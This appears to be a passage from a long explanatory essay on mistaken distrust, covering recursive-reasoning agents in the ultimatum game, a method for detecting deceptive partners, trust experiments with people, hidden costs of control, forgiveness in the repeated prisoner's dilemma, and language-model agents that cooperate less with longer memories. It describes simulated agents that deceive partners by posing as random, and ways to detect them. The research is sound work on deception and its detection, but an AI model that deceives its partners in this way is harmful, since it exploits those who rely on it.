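The deep receiver therefore loses by accepting too much, whereas sceptics are usually pictured turning down good deals. She thinks nothing she does will affect the reactive sender, and she doesn't suspect him of trickery. Alon and colleagues present their results as a model of paranoia, which fits her slowness to stop suspecting the random sender. "Helplessness", another word they use, describes her behaviour with the reactive sender more accurately.

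She knows, in a sense, what a reactive sender is, because her model of the posing sender includes his model of a simple receiver, which includes that receiver's model of a reactive sender. She could use this knowledge to get better offers, but the one-step rule stops her from applying it to the sender she is facing.

A receiver with a minimum of 0.35 should lose less. She refuses any lower offer, whatever she believes about the sender, and her refusals would push a reactive sender to offer at least 0.35.

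### When the false belief in malice fades

In these simulations, a number called the temperature controls how often agents take an action other than the one they think best. At the main setting of 0.01, they nearly always take the best one. They choose an action worth 0.1 less about once for every 22,000 times they choose the best. Alon and colleagues also ran the game at a temperature of 1, where agents choose the worse action about 90% as often as the best.

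The simple receiver can barely identify any sender in this noisier game. A sender who poses as random still fools her, though she is less certain that he is random. The deep receiver still mistakes a random sender for a strategic one, but she now attributes his randomness to repeated mistakes instead of a trick. She infers that he has a low minimum because his offers are too high for a greedier sender.

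An agent therefore sees malice in confusing behaviour only if it also thinks the behaviour is deliberate. Alon and colleagues suggest this could help explain paranoia in people, and why noise alone does not produce it. However, their study is a simulation with no human participants. They propose having people play at least 12 rounds against computer senders of different depths. They predict that more paranoid people will more often treat simple senders as sophisticated, but will do as well as anyone else against a sender that really is deceptive.

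### Must an agent look exactly one level down?

The deep receiver fails because her list is too short, so the result depends heavily on the one-step rule. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the 2023 study they attribute the rule to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, but the original framework lets an agent consider partners at every level below its own, including partners who do not model anyone.

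The deep receiver would largely escape her trap if she allowed even a small chance that the sender is reactive. Suppose she puts a 10% probability on his being reactive and divides the rest equally between random and posing. After an opening offer of 0, the probability that he is reactive rises to about 71%, because a random sender makes that offer only one time in eleven and a posing sender hardly ever does. She would then have a good reason to refuse and see what happened.

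The longer list requires more computation. If an agent considers 10 models at each level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's method requires solving on the order of 10 decision problems at the first level and 1,000 at the third. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a method that needs less computation when everyone can see the state of the environment. An agent plans against a mixture of all the lower levels. Once it has worked out how each level behaves, combining them takes time proportional only to the number of levels.

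People don't seem to follow the one-step rule either. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) had 553 people play repeated games based on rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who tends to repeat paper is at the lowest level. A player one level up expects this and plays scissors, and a player two levels up expects the scissors and plays rock.

Some participants faced computer opponents that stayed at one of three levels for 40 rounds at a time. More than 95% of them adapted to their opponents, and about 80% did so successfully at all three levels. A model in which participants spread their beliefs over several possible levels fitted their choices better than models without this kind of adaptation. Some people needed much more evidence than others before they changed their minds.

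This is good evidence that people don't follow a fixed one-step rule, but it does not show that they would escape the deep receiver's trap. In rock-paper-scissors, players see their opponent's move every round, whatever they play, but in the ultimatum game, a receiver who never refuses does not see how the sender would have responded to a refusal.

### The same mistake between partners who want the same thing

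Misjudging how deeply a partner reasons can do harm even when nobody has a reason to deceive. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents built on Llama 3.3, an older Meta language model, chose between options A and B for 15 rounds. Both agents made the same choice at the start of each game, and both earned 5 points whenever their choices differed.

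In the version where agents remembered only the last round, when both agents assumed their partner was simple and would switch, both stayed where they were and scored nothing in any of the 15 rounds. When one agent's depth was exactly one level above the other's, the pair scored the maximum of 75. Mismatched pairs averaged between 0 and 22 points across this version and a second one with a longer memory. The same pattern appeared in a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, where well-matched pairs took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup and mismatched pairs took 84 to 100.

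An agent at the highest of the three levels did well with a partner one level down, but badly with a copy of itself or with the simplest partner. The outcome depended on whether at least one of the two was right about the other's level, so greater depth was not harmful in itself.

Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's level as it plays. It keeps three models of the partner and tracks how often each correctly predicts the partner's moves. A version that always followed the most accurate model scored 70 to 75 with partners whose level was fixed, but 0 with a copy of itself, because the two kept adjusting in step. A version that chose among the models at random, favouring the more accurate ones, scored 64 to 68 with a copy of itself.

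Judging how deeply a partner reasons matters less when more than one choice would work. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points and well-matched pairs averaged 47 to 74. The poor results of some pairings in the two-option game therefore reflect a worst case, where each choice by the partner has only one right response and both agents follow their reasoning strictly.

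### Noticing that no model fits

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy that works even when the partner's true type is missing from an agent's list. With this remedy, called ℵ-IPOMDP after the Hebrew letter aleph, an agent can notice that its partner's behaviour fits none of its models, even if it can't work out what the partner is doing.

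The agent applies two checks to each type on its list:

1. It simulates many sequences of actions by a partner of that type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If the partner's real actions compress much better or much worse than the simulated ones, they are not typical of that type. Twelve identical offers compress far better than twelve random ones, so this check can catch the repetition that Bayes' rule overlooks.
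2. It compares the total reward it has received with the range of totals it would expect from a partner of that type.

The agent permanently rules out any type that fails either check. If no types remain, it stops relying on its models and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every offer, so both sides get nothing.

This policy works mainly as a threat. A posing sender can work out when his offers would fail a simple receiver's checks, so he varies them and makes them more generous so that they pass. At one setting, the ratio of his total reward to hers fell by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues also tested the method in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss. A player who reasoned more deeply had been winning 2 points a round from one who reasoned less deeply, but won nothing once the weaker reasoner used the checks.

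The checks can also hurt the receiver. At strict settings, they wrongly rule out a sender who really is random. The receiver then refuses everything, the sender ignores her refusals, and she earns almost nothing. Against a posing sender with a minimum of 0.1, some settings cut her reward by more than half compared with having no checks. A posing sender with a minimum of 0.5 will play only if the settings are loose. No setting was best against every kind of sender, and a smaller gap between the two sides' rewards can mean that both earn less.

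Alon and colleagues point out that oversensitive checks could produce something like paranoia even in an agent that does not reason deeply. Such an agent would treat harmless oddities, or its own mistaken assumptions, as signs of manipulation, and would lose out by refusing too much.

The checks were tested on shallow agents facing deeper deceivers, but not on a deep receiver facing a reactive sender. They would probably work there too, because a long run of low offers is neither typical of a random sender nor as profitable as his offers should be. But the defensive policy would be the wrong response, because the receiver would refuse every offer even as the reactive sender kept raising them.

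An agent can use the checks to detect that its partner is not at the level it assumed, but not whether the partner is deeper or simpler. Alon and colleagues suggest adding all the lower levels to the list of types the agent considers, and replacing the all-or-nothing result with a measure of how well each type fits. With the reactive sender on her list, the deep receiver could recognise him, refuse his low offers and accept once they had risen.

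## Why do over-sceptical agents fail to find out that they are wrong?

Over-sceptical agents fail to find out that they are wrong because they never see what the partners they refuse would have done. A buyer who walks away from an honest dealer, for example, never learns that the car ran well for another ten years. Mistaken distrust can therefore last indefinitely, whereas experience tends to correct mistaken trust, as when the brakes fail on a car bought from a dishonest dealer. The deep receiver in the ultimatum game has a related problem, because she accepts low offers and so never sees that a refusal would have raised them.

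### How one late delivery can end a good partnership

Suppose a purchaser orders from a supplier until the supplier's failures outnumber her successes, then stops for good. Under the formula that TRAVOS starts from, this is the same as a trust threshold of 0.5. The supplier delivers 80% of orders on time, so the purchaser would do well to keep ordering from her.

Let x be the probability that he eventually drops her. If the first delivery is late, which has a probability of 0.2, he drops her at once. If it is on time, she is one success ahead, and he will drop her only if she falls back to level and then falls one behind. Each of those is a net fall of one, just like the fall that would end the partnership from the start, so each has probability x. This gives

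x = 0.2 + 0.8x²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.25. Her lead grows by 0.6 per delivery on average, so there is some chance that she never falls behind and he never drops her. This rules out 1, so the probability that he drops her is 0.25, which is 0.2/0.8. For any partner who succeeds more than half the time, the probability of being dropped is the failure rate divided by the success rate.

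When a supplier is on time 80% of the time, four in five of the purchasers who drop her do so after a late first delivery. They estimate her reliability at 0.33 and never revise that figure, because they never order from her again. The purchasers who stay with her gradually learn how reliable she is. The average estimate across both groups settles at about 0.69, even though every purchaser has counted correctly. Purchasers who overestimate an unreliable supplier soon correct their mistake. A supplier who is on time only 20% of the time gets fewer than two orders on average before the purchaser drops her.

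The same method works for the thresholds of the credulous and sceptical car buyers. The formula gives a stranger only 0.5, so a purchaser with a threshold of 0.75 would never place a first order. The table therefore assumes that he starts with two favourable reports.

| Purchaser's trust threshold | Chance of dropping a supplier who is 80% reliable | Average orders placed with a supplier who is 20% reliable |
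|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 1.3 |

The sceptical purchaser loses the good supplier three times in four, even though her true reliability is above his threshold. His caution spares him, on average, less than half an order with the bad supplier compared with a purchaser whose threshold is 0.5. The credulous purchaser almost never loses the good supplier, but he receives about twelve late deliveries from the bad one.

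### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. An agent that avoids whatever went badly last time will look timid, though observers usually attribute this to character or culture.

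Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias can arise even if the agent only deals less often with partners who made a bad first impression, rather than avoiding them completely. In his main example, a learner tries an option whose results have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they did not. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

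Later experience dilutes good first impressions more than bad ones. If the true average is zero and the first two results average +1, ten more results bring the expected final average down to 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more result follows, the expected final average rises only to −0.67. Good and bad first impressions are equally common, but the expected final average is four times as far from zero after a bad one.

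Denrell proves that whenever a better first impression leads to more sampling, the learner's final average is too low, on average, whatever the distribution of results. The bias is larger when results vary more, and fades if the learner keeps sampling. It reverses if the learner samples more after a bad first impression than after a good one.

Bayes' rule removes only part of the problem. Denrell considers learners who know how good such options are in general and who give small samples less weight. Most of them still end up too pessimistic. In the example with two, ten and one tries, 53.4% of these learners conclude that their option is worse than average, although they all know that only half of the options are. The share rises to 57.7% when the results are noisier. The learners' beliefs are still right on average, because the pessimists have less evidence and so hold milder opinions than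 the optimists.

### What people learn when they see every outcome

Psychologists have used the trust game to measure mistaken distrust. One player receives some money and can keep it or hand it to an anonymous partner. If they hand it over, the experimenter multiplies it by four, and the partner either splits it equally or keeps it all. A player who hands over €7.50 gets back either €15 or nothing. Trusting therefore earns more on average than keeping the money if more than half of partners share.

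Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report in *Trust as a personal resource* that roughly 75% of partners usually share, and that players typically underestimate this figure by 20 to 30 percentage points. They also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and the managers guessed too low in every seminar.

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether one-sided feedback keeps this pessimism going. Participants watched 56 short videos of partners and decided whether to trust each one. One group learned what a partner had done only after trusting that partner. A second group learned it whatever they had decided, and a third never learned it.

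In *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean reports that participants thought 52% of the partners would share, when 80% did. Those who saw every outcome raised their estimate to 71% and trusted 70% of the time. The other two groups did not notice they had been too pessimistic. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that the bias vanished with full feedback, but on these figures it shrank by about two thirds, from 28 percentage points to 9.

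Feedback after trusting did not help, which is surprising because most of the partners these participants trusted must have shared. This may be because participants credited themselves with choosing well and assumed that the partners they had refused would have kept the money. If so, an over-sceptical agent can misread even its successes as evidence that its screening works.

The experiment is better evidence for why pessimism lasts than for where it comes from, since the participants were already pessimistic when they arrived. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes another explanation, in which people underestimate others to avoid harmful mistakes. Both explanations could be true. But this caution belongs in the threshold, which already depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so an agent that also lowers its estimate counts the same danger twice.

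People's actions are also less cynical than their beliefs. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two earlier experiments in which participants expected 45% and 59% of partners to share, while 79% and 90% did. The experimenters also asked what odds participants would need before risking the same money in a lottery. Based on those answers and the participants' estimates of how many partners would share, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% did in the first experiment and 56% in the second.

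Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm. Withholding the money would imply that the partner is dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult a stranger. This politeness also gives people more chances to find out that they were wrong. A program that only compares an estimate with a threshold doesn't follow this norm. With the first experiment's figures, an estimate of 45% and a threshold of 62%, it would keep its money every time and never find out whether its estimate was wrong.

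### Trust and income

Laboratory games involve small sums and strangers. To see whether mistaken distrust harms people in ordinary life, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, compared trust and income in the European Social Survey. The survey asked people in 32 countries to rate from 0 to 10 how far most people can be trusted.

In a simple model, a person decides how much money or effort to put into a venture run by a partner, who may be honest or may take everything. The true share of honest partners is π, and the person believes it is τ. Income is highest when τ equals π. Someone whose τ is too low puts in too little and misses profitable ventures, while someone whose τ is too high puts in too much and loses it to cheats.

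The size of the loss depends on how quickly returns fall as the stake grows. If the amount an honest partner pays back rises with the square root of the stake, the person obtains this share of the highest possible average gain:

1 − ((π − τ) / π)²

If 80% of partners are honest, a person who trusts nobody gains nothing, one who thinks half are honest gets 86% of the possible gain, and one who trusts everybody gets 94%. When most people are honest, complete distrust does worse than complete trust because it is further from the truth. If only 40% were honest, the person who trusted everybody would lose money.

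The survey shows a similar hump. After adjusting for education, age, employment, attitudes to risk and other characteristics, Butler and colleagues found that income rose with trust up to about 7 and then fell. People near the bottom of the scale earned 14% less than those at the peak, about as much as a college degree was worth in the same data. People who answered 10 earned 7.3% less than those at the peak.

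The best level of trust also varied with the surroundings, as the model predicts. In low-trust countries, income peaked at a lower level of trust than elsewhere. In a separate Swedish survey, income peaked among people who answered 9, and those who answered 10 earned 7.7% less. When Butler and colleagues allowed the best level to differ from person to person, they estimated it at about 6.6 in a country where the average answer is 5, so the average person there would earn more by trusting somewhat more. Most people were close enough to their best level to lose little, but one in ten lost more than 13% of their income.

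### Does distrust cause the lower income?

A survey that records trust and income at the same time cannot easily show which one affects the other. People with good incomes may have safer neighbours and more reliable colleagues, and so trust others more. Butler and colleagues reply that this could explain why income rises with trust at the lower end of the scale, but not why it falls at the upper end. That reply does little to show that scepticism itself reduces income at the lower end.

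They also try to isolate the part of trust that people inherit. If a Spaniard's answer puts him at the tenth percentile in Spain, they replace it with the answer at the tenth percentile among the children of Spanish emigrants living elsewhere in Europe. A pay rise in Spain should not affect what those children believe, and the hump remains when their answers are used. But the method does less to rule out reverse causation than it seems to, because two Spaniards get different substitute answers only if their own answers differ. If a pay rise had made one of them more trusting, it would have moved him up the Spanish ranking and raised his substitute answer too.

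Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful here. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research in Germany and the United States in which trust predicted income up to nine years later, after adjusting for earlier income. They also cite a 2025 study that found no significant effect. In societies with many murders and few charitable donations, trust was not associated with rising income, which suggests that distrust does less harm where people have good reason for it.

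Distrust probably lowers some people's income, but some of the 14% difference between groups may instead come from circumstances that make people both poorer and less trusting.

The survey also asked people whether a bank, a tradesman or a seller of food or second-hand goods had cheated them in the past five years. Butler and colleagues point out that the simple correlation between trust and being cheated is misleading, because people who have been cheated become less trusting. After using inherited trust to correct for this, they found that more trusting people were cheated more often. Being cheated gives people evidence that their trust was misplaced. The survey did not ask about honest dealers whom people had turned away, and respondents could hardly have answered such a question.

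One-sided feedback does not explain everything in these data. If it did, people who trust too much would keep getting cheated and soon learn to trust less, yet some people still answer 10. Butler and colleagues suggest that parents pass their beliefs on to their children, who revise them slowly, which would preserve too much trust as well as too little.

### Small trials and fixed trial periods

An agent can correct mistaken distrust only by getting evidence about partners it would otherwise refuse to deal with. It can do this by deciding in advance how many times to deal with each partner before judging them. Denrell notes that the bias he describes disappears when the number of samples is fixed from the start.

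If the purchaser always gives a supplier five orders before applying his rule, the chance that he ever drops the 80% reliable supplier falls from 25% to about 7%. But he also gives five orders to the supplier who is only 20% reliable, and gets four late deliveries on average instead of 1.3. Denrell acknowledges this drawback, and does not think it sensible to keep trying an option whose early results are much worse than those of the others. Dropping a good supplier by mistake also matters little if another good one is easy to find.

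Small trial orders are cheaper. Suppose a full order gains the purchaser 1 if it is on time and loses him 1 if it is late, and a trial order is a tenth of the size. If he has just dropped the good supplier, he needs only 1.7 trial orders on average before her record is level again. Each full order he then places with her gains him 0.6 on average, while each trial order with the bad supplier loses him 0.06 on average. The average gain from one full order with a good supplier therefore covers the average loss from ten trials with bad ones.

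Trial orders are less worthwhile when failures are expensive. If a late delivery loses three times what a punctual one earns, a full order with the good supplier earns only 0.2 on average, and a trial with the bad one loses 0.22. The agent also has to run trials when its estimate of a supplier is low, because otherwise it never gets the evidence that could correct a mistaken estimate. A patient cheat may deliver small orders punctually to win a large one, so a trial is most informative when the supplier has no reason to treat small and large orders differently.

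Some experimental evidence supports learning through small stakes. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, participants played many rounds of a trust game with partners shown as White or Arab men. They could invest all of a €4 stake in a partner or split it with him and end the round. Fair partners of either ethnicity repaid the investment 75% of the time and unfair ones 25% of the time. The participants' ethnic bias in trust shrank with experience.

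### Learning from other people's dealings

A purchaser can also ask other customers about their experience. This costs little and doesn't expose him to late deliveries, although rivals can file false complaints. It works best when the other customers have judged the supplier independently. If ten purchasers each stop ordering when failures exceed successes in their own dealings, the chance that all ten drop the 80% reliable supplier is about one in a million. Someone will almost certainly still be ordering from her and can tell the others that she is reliable.

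If the ten instead pool their records and all follow the pooled score, the chance that they all drop her is 25%, the same as for a single purchaser. If they do, no one orders from her, so no new reports arrive. Denrell describes the same problem in online reviews. Customers avoid products with poor reviews, so those products get few new reviews, and an undeserved bad rating lasts longer than an undeserved good one. Pooled records therefore need some customers who will buy despite a poor score, so that new reports can correct it if it is wrong.

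Accurate figures may also change people's behaviour less than their beliefs. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told some participants that they had a 46% chance of doubling their money, and others that they had an 80% chance. In a lottery, the better odds raised the share who took the risk from 29% to 78%. In a trust game with the same odds, the difference was significantly smaller, partly because people given a 46% chance were more willing to trust a person than to enter the lottery.

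### Keeping track of refused partners

In *Why So Cynical?*, the participants who saw every outcome could see what the partners they refused went on to do. Agents seldom get this information in practice, but they can collect some of it themselves. A purchaser who turns down a supplier can note what the supplier promised and check a month later whether she delivered on time to whoever placed the order instead. A car buyer who disbelieved a dealer can look up whether the car passed its next inspection.

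Finding out whether a refusal was a mistake takes time, and sometimes requires a fee or another customer's permission. A software agent can log every refusal with almost no effort, but it still has to find out how each one turned out. Statements are usually easier to check than deals. A claim that a car is safe can be checked even if nobody buys the car, but nobody can check whether a delivery would have arrived on time if it was never ordered.

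The record of refused suppliers with other customers can also mislead a purchaser. A supplier may take more care with a large customer than with a small one, or may treat a purchaser worse because he made his distrust obvious. The suppliers who found other customers may also have been the better ones among those he refused, in which case their record would make the whole group look more reliable than it was. Suppliers whom everyone turned down have no record, so a purchaser can learn about them only by placing an order.

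## Does distrust make the other side less cooperative?

Distrust can make the other side less cooperative in two ways. Some people do less for a partner who shows distrust, and some refuse to cooperate after their partner has refused. Experiments have found both effects in people, but their size varies widely, and cooperation also breaks down for reasons that have little to do with distrust.

These effects can make a mistaken belief look correct. A buyer who doubts his supplier may write penalties into the contract for every failure he can think of. If she responds by doing only what the contract requires, he will take this as proof that his doubts were right.

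### The hidden costs of control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this kind of reaction in a laboratory game between a principal, acting as employer, and an agent, acting as worker. The worker starts with 120 points and the employer with none. The employer gets 2 points for every point the worker gives up. Before the worker chooses how much to give, the employer can set a minimum or leave the worker free to give nothing.

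A worker who cared only about his own points would give nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when forced, so an employer who expected such workers should always impose the minimum. Each worker stated in advance what he would give with and without the minimum. The size of the minimum differed between three versions of the game.

| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
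|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the employer's average income from about 50 points to 24. A minimum of 20 raised it, because it forced selfish workers to give enough to offset the smaller contributions of the others. Most workers gave less when a minimum was imposed, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The two complaints are hard to separate, and a worker might resent the limit without feeling distrusted.

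Whether control benefits the employer depends on the mix of workers. Suppose selfish workers give 0 points when free and 10 under a minimum of 10, while generous workers give 30 when free and 15 under the minimum. With control, the employer gains 10 points from each selfish worker and loses 15 from each generous one, so it helps only if more than 60% of workers are selfish. An employer who wrongly thinks 80% are selfish will impose the minimum, see most workers give little, and never find out what they would have given freely.

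Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden costs of control*. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. FORRT's replication database classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) also describe the evidence from different countries as mixed, and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react to control.

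### Control in paid work

In *Adverse effects of control*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) tested the idea on online workers who did not know they were in a study. The workers entered five pieces of information about each of 20 pictures from lacrosse matches. They could skip any picture by declaring it unreadable, and they earned a flat dollar however well they worked. They then did a second set of 20. Some worked under the same terms, while others were told they would lose their pay if they declared more than 8 unreadable.

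The new rule reduced the number of correctly handled pictures by 5.5%. The loss was 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures, 8.3% on the middle third, and close to zero on the easiest. The overall loss came from workers who had spent more time than most on the first set, whose output fell by 8.7%. The rule did not change the output of less motivated workers.

Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a rule that was easy to evade, since a lazy worker could call every picture readable and type in nonsense. The experiment therefore isolates the harm done by control, and it gives little evidence about whether a more effective rule would do enough good to outweigh that harm. Other field studies they cite found that monitoring reduced employee theft and raised output in simple jobs. In a job with several parts, monitoring improved the part the employer watched and worsened the rest.

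For a sceptical purchaser, how the effect varies with difficulty may matter more than the average effect. He can easily check whether a crate arrived on time, but the supplier is likely to withdraw effort that is harder to check, such as ringing round at the weekend to replace a missing part.

### A suspicious first move

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so cooperating is worthwhile only for its effect on later rounds.

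Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy for this game. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Two such players cooperate throughout and average 3 points each.

Suspicious tit-for-tat is ordinary tit-for-tat except that the player defects in the first round. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, that one defection is enough to prevent joint cooperation.

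| Round | Suspicious player | Ordinary player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 |
| 3 | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 |

The alternation never stops, because each player keeps punishing the other's last punishment. Both average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Compared with steady cooperation, the suspicious player is ahead after one round and after three, level after five, and behind after every later round. Two suspicious players do far worse, because each copies the other's opening defection forever and gets 1 point a round.

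The precaution saves him only one point, in the first round, against a partner who always defects, but it loses him an average of half a point per round against an ordinary tit-for-tat player for as long as they deal with each other.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, call the same strategy "exploitive" because some players open with a defection to take advantage of a lenient partner. The partner sees only the defection and cannot tell whether fear or greed motivated it.

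### When errors look like betrayal

Two players who both start out trusting can also end up taking turns defecting if each occasionally does the opposite of what he intends, as when a flood delays a delivery. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they begin to alternate.

Only another error can end the alternation. If the player who is about to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player who is about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another error restores the alternation.

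When errors are rare and equally likely for both players, we can find how much time the pair spends in each pattern. Let e be the chance of an error by one player in one round. Either player's error ends joint cooperation, so the pair leaves it at a rate of 2e. From the alternation, one player's error leads back to joint cooperation and the other's leads to joint defection, each at a rate of e. Over a long game, moves between any two patterns must balance, so the pair spends half as much time in joint cooperation as in alternation. The same argument gives the same result for joint defection. The shares are therefore a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the average payoff is

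¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who tossed coins to choose their moves would earn the same. Rarer errors delay the decline but do not improve this long-run average. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds, and the alternation that follows lasts about another 50.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat shortens feuds by having a player always cooperate after the partner cooperates, and still cooperate with probability g after the partner defects. A higher g ends feuds sooner but makes defecting more tempting. The best g is the highest at which a partner gains nothing by defecting.

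Consider a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the partner, who is cooperating again, then gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating once does not pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g ≤ 1/3

If the generous player forgives with probability g, a partner who always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than steady cooperation if g is at most 1/2. A tighter limit of 1/3 also applies, so a generous player should forgive one defection in three, without letting the partner know in advance which one.

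With g at 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to only two more rounds of retaliation on average. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, compared with the 2.25 that ordinary tit-for-tat players eventually fall to. But generous players do worse against a partner who always defects, averaging 0.67 points a round while ordinary tit-for-tat players get about 1.

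The right amount of forgiveness increases when cooperation brings larger benefits, because a cheat then has more to lose from the same chance of retaliation.

### How people deal with errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested whether people forgive in this way when they can't be sure a defection was deliberate. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with the same partner with probability 7/8. In most sessions, a computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew this could happen, and they learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

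A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. The table shows results from the last four games of the sessions where the partner gained 8. Leniency is how often players kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often players who had begun to retaliate went back to cooperating.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
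|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more lenient when a defection might have been an error, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. With a 1/16 chance of error, this leniency kept cooperation as high as in the game without errors.

Most lenient players waited for a second or third defection before they retaliated. Few seem to have forgiven at random, as a generous tit-for-tat player does. A common strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A cheat can exploit this by defecting every other round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cheat would average 4 points a round and the lenient player 1.5.

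Cooperative strategies still earned more than uncooperative ones when the benefit of cooperating was at least twice its cost, and the successful strategies were lenient. When the benefit was only one and a half times the cost, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most, so distrust was the right policy there. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records that other researchers successfully replicated the study in 2016.

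Even with the largest benefit and a 1/8 chance of error, an estimated 23% of players always defected. This strategy did badly against their actual partners, though it would have been the best reply if most of them had also been defectors. Fudenberg and colleagues interpret the constant defection as a sign that players had not fully learned how others behaved.

### Language-model agents with long memories

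The people in that experiment used their memory to be patient. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 65% of players looked back more than one round when there were errors, compared with 28% when there were none. By contrast, language-model agents often become less cooperative when they can see further back.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. It used seven openly available models, all well behind the strongest models of 2026. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game (three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool) and the traveller's dilemma (each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other). The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and were instructed to aim for long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past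 rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

Agents that could see no past rounds rarely cooperated in the trust game or, with one exception, in the public goods game. Cooperation was usually highest when agents could see between one and five past rounds. As the visible history grew further, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at about 95% or more in the other ten.

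| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 10 rounds | With 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the 18 declines are very small, such as Mistral's in the trust game. Liu and colleagues think the severe ones occur because an occasional defection provokes a retaliation, and the record of both stays in view for dozens of rounds and discourages the agents from cooperating again. This resembles the feud between tit-for-tat players, except that an agent with a long history in view reacts to many old defections at once.

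To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the drop had been caused by the history's content rather than its length. But this does not show that the agents had been too suspicious of the real records, which contained many defections.

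Distrust may also be the wrong word for what changed. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning. With a longer history, words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent as with a short one, but words about trust and sustaining cooperation were much rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. The agents seem to have planned less for future cooperation, without expressing more fear of betrayal.

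The researchers tested this explanation by training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned both to think ahead and to cooperate. An agent that cooperates almost regardless of what its partner does would also be easy to exploit.

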